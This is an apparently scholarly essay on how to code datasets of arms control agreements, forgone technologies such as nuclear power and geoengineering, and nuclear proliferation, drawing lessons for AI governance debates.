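Clarity is the factor that comes closest to being tested. Scharre and Lamberth say that complete bans do better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and they give submarine warfare and aerial bombing as examples of the weaker kind. The appendix codes the submarine rules as "regulated use" but the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as "banned use", though bombing defended cities remained legal. Under the lenient rule, 10 of 13 bans on use succeeded, compared with 1 of 3 regulations of use. Moving the 1907 rule to "regulated use" makes the pattern clearer, with 10 of 12 bans and 1 of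 4 regulations succeeding. The claim holds either way, but it rests on very few cases.

Some bans also look simpler than they are. The treaty on cluster munitions forbids them "under any circumstances", but its definition exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs over four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell of this kind. Whether a coder called the rule simple would depend on whether they read the operative article or the definitions, so a codebook would have to say which part of the treaty to code.

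The number of countries needed for an agreement is hard to code. Nelson (2013) coded 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010 in a doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, including how many states took part. Of the 22 negotiations with more than two parties, 19 produced an agreement (86 percent), compared with 16 of the 21 between two parties (76 percent). This seems to contradict the view that control is easier when fewer countries must agree, but the gap would disappear if two or three negotiations had ended differently. Nelson also counted the states that took part, while Scharre and Lamberth mean the states whose cooperation an agreement needs. Coding the latter would require a rule, such as counting the countries able to build the weapon at the time.

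### Agreements that nobody made

Any success rate from Scharre and Lamberth's table is a share of attempts at arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start instead from opportunities for it. As evidence that arms control is rare, they cite military spending, which was $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output, rather than a count of agreements. They argue that states have always armed largely free of agreed limits. For them, a missing agreement is one that two sides didn't make even though it would have left both better off, because each could have kept its relative position without paying for the weapons.

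The usual explanation is that states fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can let others in to look, so the puzzle is why it refuses. They model two states, one that might arm and one that watches. A deal without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of one attempt to arm in secret, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it. S is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is the payoff the cheating state expects once it has the new weapon, V is its payoff if the deal breaks down, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is what a state risks by cheating, since the deal ends if the weapon works or if the other state detects the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

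If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the deal needs no inspectors. If they don't, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. In the model it can always raise τ far enough, so the two sides would always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. But real inspectors also learn where the bases are and how weak the defences are, which the watching state could use in a war. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to reassure the watching state and low enough to be safe for the arming state.

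Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three settings: the inspections of Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers' talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. Using a dataset of national military capabilities, they calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all spending on these arms races, whether or not the trade-off caused it, but they infer from it that the trade-off accounts for a substantial portion of failures.

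Between the world wars, states agreed to limit large warships in 1922 and 1930 but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and conscription could quickly fill an army. France insisted on inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because they would have seen how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

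Scharre and Lamberth's table has a row for the size of navies, coded "short lived", but none for these failed talks on aircraft and armies, or for the failed American and Soviet talks of 1964 on freezing the number of missiles and bombers. The failed talks are negative cases, since governments discussed limits and could have adopted them. Coe and Vaynman compare the 1964 proposals with SALT I, a similar agreement that the two countries reached, and argue that the main difference was that satellites could detect missile launchers by the time of SALT I. SALT I therefore limited launchers and not the missiles inside them.

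Coe and Vaynman still don't provide a full list of cases. In their online appendix, they say they considered essentially the full range of possible deals for Iraq and the interwar period, but for the later Cold War they chose two pairs of negotiations. The unit of analysis for a full list might be each pair of rival states, for each type of weapon, in each decade. That list would have thousands of rows, nearly all without an agreement. For each row, a researcher would have to judge whether a deal could have made both sides better off, and knowing what happened could easily bias that judgement.

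### From a proposal to a binding rule

Several workable sets of cases fall between every missed opportunity and only the famous treaties. The dataset behind Kreps (2018), *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives the dates on which they were signed and entered into force, if they did. Because it starts from proposals, it includes failures that a list of treaties would miss. Coders can use the dates to record two fairly objective outcomes, whether states signed an agreement and whether it became law, but not whether anyone behaved differently.

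Nelson starts from negotiations and counts each one as a success if it produced an agreement. Of the 43 negotiations, 35 succeeded, which is 81 percent, although the dissertation gives 78. The failures include the sixteen years of talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe that ended in 1989 and the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons but disagreed over missile defence. Including failed negotiations makes arms control look less successful for some types of weapon. Scharre and Lamberth code the bans on weapons in space, on the moon and on the seabed as successes, but only 3 of the 8 negotiations in Nelson's category for sea and space weapons led to an agreement.

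Nelson's inclusion rules are unusually explicit, and they show how much the denominator of a success rate can depend on convenience. She left out the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions because humanitarian groups had pushed for them, and others because the United States did not take part or the documents were not in English. She also excluded negotiations with more than 55 states because the coding software couldn't handle them. Student coders filled in the table, and Nelson notes that a second coding to check reliability would have been ideal. The resulting dataset suits a study of how the United States bargains, but it is a poor guide to how often governments worldwide reach agreement.

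*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to study states that sign agreements but don't ratify them. The gap between signing and ratifying was 28 percent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty on weapons sales. It was 100 percent for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but only because the negotiators designed the deal as a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Coding it as "not ratified" treats a design choice as a failure, and "not applicable" would have been a better value.

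The Outer Space Treaty shows why ratification and restraint need separate columns. A quarter of its signatories haven't ratified it, yet Scharre and Lamberth's table lists it in two rows and codes both "successful". The countries that mattered were those able to put weapons in orbit. Crootof's last criterion, which covers both how many states support a ban and which ones, fits this case better than any percentage. It also fits the opposite case of the Mine Ban Treaty, which 164 states had joined by 2022 but the United States, Russia and China had not.

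Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether an agreement's design explains the gap by counting its verification mechanisms and recording whether it had dispute procedures and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with ratification. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. Coe and Vaynman would partly disagree. In their view, domestic hawks can block a treaty because the security risks of inspection rule out the monitoring that would satisfy them. But the two accounts concern different stages, and agreements that were too hard to monitor may never have been signed, so a study of ratification would miss them. The null result therefore provides little evidence about whether verification helps states reach a deal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also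 warn against applying the result to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

Researchers who use the same database can still study different sets of agreements. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab narrowed the Uppsala collection to agreements from 1963 onwards with the United States, Russia or China among the signatories. That set is suitable for studying how nuclear powers write their agreements, but not what makes them sign, because it excludes agreements that none of the three signed.

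### One row or six

After choosing which agreements to include, a researcher must decide how many rows to give them. Scharre and Lamberth put five American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons in one row: SALT I, SALT II, START, SORT and New START. They code that row as "legally binding" and "successful". Nelson gives each of the five its own row and adds a sixth, START II.

The grouped row hides differences that matter in the rest of the table. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both countries broadly kept to its limits for several years. Elsewhere, the appendix codes a proposed submarine ban as "failed—treaty never ratified". START II, which the grouped row omits, never entered into force. Nelson's table codes both SALT II and START II as successes because the negotiators reached an agreement. Researchers following different sensible rules could therefore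 code START II as a success, code it as a failure, or leave it out.

Grouping agreements differently also changes the success rate. If a researcher split the row on long-range nuclear weapons into its five agreements and the row on nuclear-free zones into its four treaties, and kept the code "successful" for each, the strict success rate would rise from 32 percent to 42 percent (20 of 48) with no new information about any of them. Merging the two rows for the Outer Space Treaty would lower the original rate to 30 percent (12 of 40). The five agreements on long-range nuclear weapons also overlap, like the acid rain elements in the International Regimes Database, since Scharre and Lamberth think that each Cold War agreement made the next one more likely.

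One row for the whole chain suits a study of whether two rivals can limit a weapon over decades, and one row per treaty suits a study of which terms last. A dataset can serve both if it has one row per treaty and a column naming the chain, so that users can group the rows or adjust the statistics for the overlap.

### A code needs a date

An agreement's success can also change after someone has coded it. Scharre and Lamberth published their appendix in October 2022, but they took it from Scharre's earlier work on autonomous weapons, so some codes may be older than that. Three rows have since gone out of date.

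New START limited the United States and Russia to equal numbers of deployed long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a five-year extension that took effect on 3 February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

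The Mine Ban Treaty lost members for the first time in December 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Scharre and Lamberth had mentioned that Finland and Ukraine talked of leaving in 2014, and had suggested that Russia's neighbours might come to see the treaty as a military disadvantage. Ukraine, which can't complete a withdrawal while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for. In March 2025, Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

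| Row | Code in the appendix | Code as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I to New START | successful | successful in limiting arsenals until 2023; Russian compliance hard to check from 2023; no treaty in force since February 2026 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | generally successful, with some exceptions | generally successful until 2025; five withdrawals and one declared suspension by countries near Russia |
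| Convention on Cluster Munitions | generally successful, with some exceptions | generally successful among members; one withdrawal, in 2025 |

The strict count falls from 13 to 12, or 29 percent of the agreements. The lenient count stays at 35 and cannot fall, because it includes any agreement that restrained states for a while, even if they later abandoned it. The phrase "generally successful, with some exceptions" is nearly as insensitive to later events. It covered the Mine Ban Treaty before any state had left and could still cover it after five departures, and nobody has said how many departures would make it false. Recording the number of members, withdrawals and known violations would let readers set their own threshold.

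A withdrawal also means different things in different agreements. If one side leaves a treaty between two rivals, the treaty ends, and leaving may be a reasonable response to the other side's cheating. When a country leaves a ban with more than 150 members, the others are still bound, and most of them have no reason to follow. A column that recorded only whether any state had withdrawn would code the end of a two-party treaty the same way as Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions ban.

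The dates need checking. Coe and Vaynman's appendix places SALT I in 1979, fifteen years after the failed 1964 proposals. Scharre and Lamberth date it to 1972, as does Nelson, and 1979 is the year of SALT II. The mistake does little harm to the argument about satellites, but it nearly doubles the time between the failure and the success, which would distort any measure of how long better monitoring took to produce a deal. Counts of members also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data list 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, and they note that current United Nations records list 25.

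*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021) measures how long agreements last, which avoids having to label them "successful". Two coders should agree on start and end dates more easily than on whether an agreement worked. But length alone can mislead, because some agreements have a planned end. Of the 35 agreements in Nelson's table, 20 were permanent, 6 had an expiry date, 5 were renewable, and 4 fell into none of these groups. New START ran for 15 years, the full term that its text allowed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date and lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The missile treaty lasted about twice as long, but only New START reached its planned end. A table can capture this difference by recording each agreement's planned term, its actual end date and the reason it ended.

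## Coding what was never built: lists of forgone technologies

Forgone technologies are those that somebody had reason to pursue but that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They are harder to code than treaties because they often leave no text or signing date to start from. An official may have dropped the idea in a meeting whose minutes don't record the reason. The archive then looks much the same whether nobody wanted the technology, it would have cost too much, or someone stopped it for fear of harm.

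The reason a technology was never built matters in debates about AI because some people believe that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. A valuable technology that people gave up out of fear of harm is evidence against that belief, but a technology that didn't work is not. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, found 18 plateaus in eleven series of performance data. Plateaus often last for decades, so a long stall is weak evidence that anyone opposed the technology.

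People can also fail to notice opposition when it slows a whole industry. In *We can prevent progress*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that people don't think of the US drug industry as slowed by its regulator because they are used to its pace.

### A list of about 160 candidates

The widest survey is by Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas groups delayed technologies by the apparent reason for the delay:

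| Reason for delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | the flying shuttle, which reached weaving in 1733, after five thousand years |
| Doubt about the law | mechanised sawmills in England, which investors wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local taste | electric cars in the United States, which lost buyers because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring |
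| Government policy | firearms in Tokugawa Japan |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles |
| Earlier choices of technology | neural networks, because early money and attention went to a rival approach to AI |

The essay also lists technologies that governments abandoned or never pursued. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States gave up Project Westford, a plan to protect its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The list also includes the many states that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes.

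A coder could use the reasons for delay as a fixed list of values, but not the entries on abandonment. Maas introduces those ten entries as showing a range of reasons, but six of them, including OGAS, Westford and Teller's bomb, give no reason. Someone would have to research those six before recording why each was abandoned.

The essay draws on a longer list in an online spreadsheet. Maas wrote in internet forum comments that the list had about 160 candidate cases and that many needed much more investigation. The spreadsheet includes ratings, which Maas calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to artificial general intelligence. The list doesn't seem to have become a published dataset since, although Maas has written newer essays about a separate collection of premodern technologies.

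Maas argues that any list of forgone technologies is probably too short, because unbuilt technologies end up in footnotes or leave no public record, while dangerous weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember. Historians may also assume that a project ended because it could never have worked, when its backers at the time thought it could. This is a good argument that cases are undercounted, but it doesn't show that restraint is common. Technologies that people dropped because they were useless are also missing from the records, and there are probably far more of those. Historians also sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat an unworkable project as viable, since engineers who lose their funding have good reason to say that the project would have worked.

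Maas notes that the motives varied. In some cases people seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others the cause was political instability or infighting. Only in a few does the reason seem to have been real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public opinion. Those few cases, rather than all 160, are relevant to whether fear of harm can stop a technology.

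### Three temptations and their price

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts tried to collect only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The concerns might be ethical, or about risks to people with no recourse, or about risks the decision-maker doesn't believe in. Researchers were to answer a standard set of questions about each case, but the guide to those questions was still listed as forthcoming on the project's page in October 2023.

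The results are in a table, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which the group last changed in the same month. It has three investigated cases:

| Technology | Key actors | Value resisted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | global organisations, large countries | $10¹²–10¹³ a year by mid-century | 1974 / 2006 to present |
| Nuclear power | some countries | $10⁹–10¹⁰ and 10³–10⁴ lives a year | 1964 / 1987 / 2011 to present |
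| Vaccine challenge trials | drug companies, ethics boards | $10¹²–10¹³ and 10⁵–10⁶ lives for COVID-19 | 1974 to present |

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case study behind each row. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) covers putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, and side effects, such as weaker solar power, at about $100 billion or less. The world would avoid $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century. But the world wouldn't make this decision as a whole, and Heninger thinks a large country is most likely to go ahead. Heninger puts that country's net benefit at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the figure in the table.

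*Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) assumes that a fifth of US electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switches from coal to nuclear. Heninger estimates that under different regulation nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. One way to reach roughly that gap is to start with nuclear power at $150 per megawatt-hour, 80 percent of it for construction. Building at South Korean prices would cut the construction part to a quarter and the total to $60, while coal costs $70–160. Heninger then adds about $30 billion a year of avoided climate damage and 20,000 avoided deaths from air pollution. The two dollar amounts total about $46 billion a year, so the 10¹⁰ in the table has to mean "tens of billions", not an upper limit of ten billion.

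In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is faster than waiting for them to catch it. Heninger's *Vaccine challenge trials* (AI Impacts, 2023) starts from an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic caused $10–22 trillion in losses and 1.1–1.4 million deaths in the United States over 25 months. If challenge trials had brought vaccines two months earlier, the country would have avoided two twenty-fifths of both, or $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths. Heninger multiplies the money by four and the deaths by six to get worldwide figures.

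This estimate is fragile. When Heninger compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines arrived, he finds that two months would have saved only about 20,000 lives, although he considers both figures too low. Saving two months also depends on researchers having finished their preparations by July 2020. Heninger says this preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as little as eight, but nobody had identified the virus eight months before July 2020.

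The "value resisted" column thus mixes a yearly gain for the whole world several decades from now, a yearly gain for one country, and a single total for one pandemic. None of these is the gain to whoever made the decision. Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), he writes that it isn't clear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by launching two months sooner, but Korzekwa is unsure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly.

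### Cases that pass one rule and fail the other

Maas includes promising technologies that people delayed or gave up for any reason, while AI Impacts requires a particular reason. Most of the examples in *Paths Untaken* would fail the narrower rule:

| Case | Maas's rule | AI Impacts' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | passes | fails: nobody had thought of it |
| Mechanised sawmills | passes | fails: investors were unsure of the law |
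| French hovertrains | passes | fails: officials had conflicts of interest |
| US military research on "machines that think", cut in the early 1990s | passes | fails: the money went to more practical computing |
| Weather control in the Vietnam era | passes | depends on why states signed the treaties that ended it |
| Geoengineering | passes | passes |
| Dietary restrictions | fails: not a technology that people expected to spread | on AI Impacts' list of plausible cases |

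The lists can also classify the same project differently. Maas includes Excalibur, an American plan for missile defence in space, among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts hasn't investigated it but puts it on a separate list of cases in which people failed to pursue their own interests for some reason other than concern for others.

AI Impacts' rule is also hard to apply without naming the decision-maker. Drug companies were tempted by challenge trials, and the risk would have fallen on the volunteers, so the case passes if the companies decide. But Heninger blames much of the delay on ethics boards, which face criticism for approving a bad study and get little credit for approving a good one. A board that refuses for this reason is protecting itself, so the case fails if the board decides. Challenge trials were also only partly resisted,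 as Heninger acknowledges, since ethics boards have approved dozens for diseases such as malaria and cholera.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used a rule somewhere between the two. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and whose research or uptake seems far slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. She doesn't require that the harm fall on someone other than the decision-maker.

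None of these lists includes failed attempts at restraint. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), Heninger uses the AI Impacts cases to argue that countries could stop AI progress for a long time without a global police state, and says most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years. One reader replied that the examples left out technologies that people had tried and failed to stop. Without those failures, the lists can't show how often restraint works.

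### Restraint, or a worse product?

The main objection to Maas's survey concerned electric cars. A reader found it very implausible that masculinity was the deciding factor in their losing out to petrol cars, since batteries couldn't keep up with petrol engines until recent advances in lithium-ion cells. Another reader answered that taste and engineering are hard to separate. Buyers saw electric cars as feminine partly because the cars made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand, and batteries might have improved sooner if more people had bought them.

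Both readers have a point, which makes this hard to code. A technology may be forgone because it is expensive, but expensive because opposition kept people from building it. Korzekwa describes this for nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of a plant by a steady fraction, as happens with most new technologies. Regulation and protest then slowed construction, so engineers learned less from it. Geoengineering has a similar loop, because governments won't use it without outdoor experiments and opponents have blocked the experiments.

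AI Impacts' search for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, meaning cases where progress jumps ahead after a pause, looks for pauses with an outside cause, such as regulation or war, and not those caused by technical difficulty. That is a sensible distinction, but a coder needs evidence to apply it. Several kinds are available, and each can mislead:

- **Estimates from the time.** In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, and it has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The forecast shows that well-informed people expected reactors to be worth building. But the Commission also promoted nuclear power, and it had already lowered its forecast.
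- **Prototypes.** A working machine is not always a useful one. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used such vessels in combat for almost two centuries. According to *Human agency at stake*, the technology of the day couldn't provide the propulsion and life support they needed.
- **Stated reasons.** A government that cancels an expensive project can claim credit for its restraint, so private minutes are better evidence than a press release.
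- **Later revival.** Electric cars came back once batteries had improved, which suggests that performance had held them back. A technology that returns unchanged after a ban ends was more likely restrained.

The following codebook turns this evidence into columns. Each row is one decision-maker's choice about one technology.

| Column | Values | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | name and date, or "no single decision" | who could have gone ahead, and when they chose not to |
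| Expected value | worthwhile, not worthwhile, disputed, unknown | use estimates of the decision-maker's own gain, made before the decision |
| Working version | useful scale, trial only, none, unknown | count use in other countries |
| Stated reason | harm to others, harm to self, cost or performance, rivalry, unknown | prefer private records; allow several |
| Source of high cost | the technology, rules or opposition, both, not applicable, unknown | compare costs before and after the rules, and in places without them |
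| Revival | after rules or opinion changed, after the technology or demand changed, none, unknown | give the date of the check |

The coder then chooses an outcome. "Restraint" means the technology looked worthwhile at the time and fear of harm stopped it. "Unviable" means it looked too costly or didn't work, and opposition wasn't the cause. "Other politics" covers projects that ended because of rivalry or infighting. "Mixed" covers cases where opposition and the technology's own defects both mattered, and "unknown" covers cases with too little evidence. A different person should fill in the revival column last, to guard against hindsight.

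### A clear case and a doubtful one

Nuclear power gives an example of each, because Germany closed plants that were already running while the United States mostly stopped building new ones.

| Column | Germany closes its plants | United States stops building reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Merkel's government, 2011 | no single decision, from the late 1970s |
| Expected value | worthwhile | disputed |
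| Working version | useful scale | useful scale |
| Stated reason | harm to self and others | harm to others (the regulator); cost (the builders) |
| Source of high cost | not applicable | both |
| Revival | none by 2023 | after demand changed |
| **Outcome** | **restraint** | **mixed** |

The best evidence on Germany is that Merkel decided both ways. Her government reversed an earlier coalition's plan to phase out nuclear power, then chose to close the plants after all following the Fukushima accident in Japan and huge protests in Germany. The plants hadn't become worse in the meantime. Heninger also cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents saved only $0.2 billion a year. The study came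 after the decision, so it can't be used to fill the "expected value" cell, but it supports the code.

An accident would have harmed Germans, so the German case passes AI Impacts' rule only if the decision-maker is the government and not the country. The row also covers only the plant closures. Germany had started no new plants since 1982, when rising regulatory costs were already deterring builders, and a row for that lack of new construction would look more like the American one.

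In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Regulators sometimes changed the rules during construction. South Korea's much lower costs suggest that the technology needn't be so expensive. But Heninger couldn't tell whether opponents deliberately used regulation to stop nuclear power or the regulator had no incentive to keep it affordable. Either way, no one can identify a moment when someone with the power to build reactors decided not to because of the harm.

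The right code also changes over time. Heninger calculates that replacing coal with nuclear power would save $16 billion a year, but replacing natural gas would save almost nothing because gas has become cheap. A utility that chose coal in 1980 may have given up a lot of money, but one that chose gas in 2020 gave up little. Splitting the row by decade would probably give "restraint" or "mixed" for the early years and something closer to "unviable" for the later ones, unless the coder counts climate damage and deaths that the utility doesn't pay for.

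The recent revival of interest in nuclear power doesn't show that utilities in 1985 were kept from building reactors they wanted. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes AI companies pressing for faster construction, in the hope of getting 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor produces at most about one gigawatt, and development often takes ten to twenty years. The companies' interest shows only that reactors attract buyers who need a great deal of power now.

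Revival also makes AI Impacts' dates for geoengineering look too simple. Its table lists countries and global organisations as resisting the technology "to present". But Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* reports that in April 2022, before AI Impacts published the case study, a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in the hope of cooling the planet. The code is still right for governments, and a column naming the decision-maker would make that clear.

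### Do premodern cases count?

All three of AI Impacts' investigated cases begin after 1960, while Maas's go back to the first weavers. Some historians and writers on technology would object that we can learn little about the present from old cases. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that makes the path of technical change more regular, so we can say much more about it in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. On this view, a Japanese shogun's decisions about guns are poor evidence about a modern company's decisions about AI.

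Maas replies in *No True Scotland* (2026), whose title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy of protecting a generalisation by declaring that the exceptions don't belong to the group. He thinks people do this with history when they dismiss societies that took unusual technological paths as not truly technological. He examines five criteria for deciding which societies count: famous monuments and other familiar trappings, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience against rivals, and contribution to the industrial revolution.

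Maas criticises all of these criteria for what counts as a civilisation. If a civilisation is defined as a society with certain technologies, no case could count against the claim that every civilisation developed them. Defining civilisations by their monuments or art favours societies whose works survived. In the second century, for example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar, 400 to 700 feet tall by later accounts, but lightning eventually burned them down.

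Maas takes the industrial revolution more seriously but doubts that it gives a usable rule for which cases to include. Historians disagree about whether its main cause was coal, population, printing, manufacturing skill or a culture of improvement, and each answer makes a different set of earlier societies relevant. He adds that slow change can make it easier to see what one invention did, because the next one didn't arrive soon after. He therefore proposes including premodern cases and deciding afterwards how much weight each deserves, though he grants that recent societies resemble ours more closely.

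This rule works well for listing what has been possible, but less well for determining why people gave something up. For the flying shuttle, a coder would have to enter "no single decision" and then "unknown" for the expected value and the stated reason, because there is no sign that anyone considered the idea and rejected it. The wooden towers present the same difficulty because most of the evidence a coder would need burned.

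A dataset can include premodern cases without letting them determine the result if it has columns for the period and for the quality of the surviving records. Users can then compare the results with and without those cases. If most premodern cases are coded "unknown", leaving them out will reduce the number of cases but hardly change the share of classifiable cases coded as restraint. Any that have good records, as Japan's firearms restrictions may, should be coded in the same way as a modern case such as a German power station.

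## Counting developers: nuclear programmes and the spread of arms

The number of developers in a case depends on how the coder defines a developer. Scharre and Lamberth list the number of countries an agreement needs among the factors that decide whether arms control works. A country can consider building a technology, try to build it, be able to build it, or own it, and a country that does none of these may still sell the parts. Each definition gives a different count, and each count changes from year to year. Anyone who counts the companies developing frontier AI will also have to choose a definition.

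Nuclear weapons are a good case for seeing how much counts can differ, because researchers have coded the same few dozen countries for forty years. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, Meyer (1984) built the first statistical model of why particular countries became nuclear powers when they did. Meyer found that political and military factors explained the record, and that being able to make a bomb did not inevitably lead to making one. Later teams have often worked from the same histories as one another, so differences between their tables often come from coding rules.

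### One technology, several counts

*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) lists the 21 countries that Jo and Gartzke consider to have had a nuclear weapons programme up to 2002, with a paragraph on each. The table below counts them in each of four years. Ownership of weapons begins with the first test for the five declared nuclear powers and on Jo and Gartzke's date for the others.

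| Year | Countries with a programme | Countries with weapons | Countries trying, without weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1970 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 1985 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| 2000 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

In 1985 the number of nuclear developers was 7 if you count countries with weapons, 9 if you count countries trying to get them, and 16 if you count both. Between 1970 and 1985 the number of countries with weapons rose by one, while the number trying to get them rose from one to nine. By 2000 more countries had weapons and far fewer were trying to get them. A researcher who entered "9" because nine countries have nuclear weapons today would miss these differences and use a number that negotiators in 1985 could not have known.

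Researchers count 31 countries that reached nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb, between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them went on to acquire weapons. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, used the term "virtual" nuclear weapon states in *Atomic Bombast* (1996) for countries that have the knowledge, technology and access to nuclear material but have chosen not to build a bomb.

Jo and Gartzke score a country's ability to build nuclear weapons from 0 to 7. A country gets one point for each of seven resources: uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production, and electricity. They infer several of these from ordinary industry, so a country that makes crude steel or aluminium gets the point for metallurgists. The points are all-or-nothing because they saw no clear way to say how much steel or electricity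 was enough. They also dropped three items from Meyer's earlier list, including cement, because too many countries had them. The new scores still correlate at 0.987 with scores based on Meyer's list, so the choice of items hardly matters. However, the score can't distinguish a country that could build a bomb in two years from one that only has a broad industrial base.

An agreement may need far fewer countries than any of these counts includes. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear weapon activities in November 1990 with a joint declaration that only the two of them had to sign, although Jo and Gartzke list 14 active programmes at that time.

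### Counting the suppliers

Many of the countries on the list needed nuclear technology or fuel from abroad. In Jo and Gartzke's notes, Taiwan got a reactor from Canada, South Korea signed a deal with France for a plant to extract plutonium, Iraq negotiated with France for reactors, Brazil signed a nuclear accord with Germany, and Iran had a fuel contract with the United States and later bought a reactor from China. Someone trying to stop these five programmes might have found it easier to put pressure on the five suppliers.

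*Spreading Temptation* uses a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It reports that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed at it, especially if they faced a security threat. Miller takes the opposite view of nuclear energy programmes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which counts both pursuing and acquiring weapons as proliferation.

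A dataset that doesn't separate civilian nuclear supply from weapons development can bias tests of whether civilian reactors lead to weapons programmes. For countries that never openly declared their weapons, Jo and Gartzke start the programme in the year when nuclear activity visibly increased, which includes buying or building any reactor except a small one for basic research. They date Iraq's programme from the year it began negotiating for French reactors. If a researcher used these dates to test the effect of civilian reactors, some of the link would come from the coding rule.

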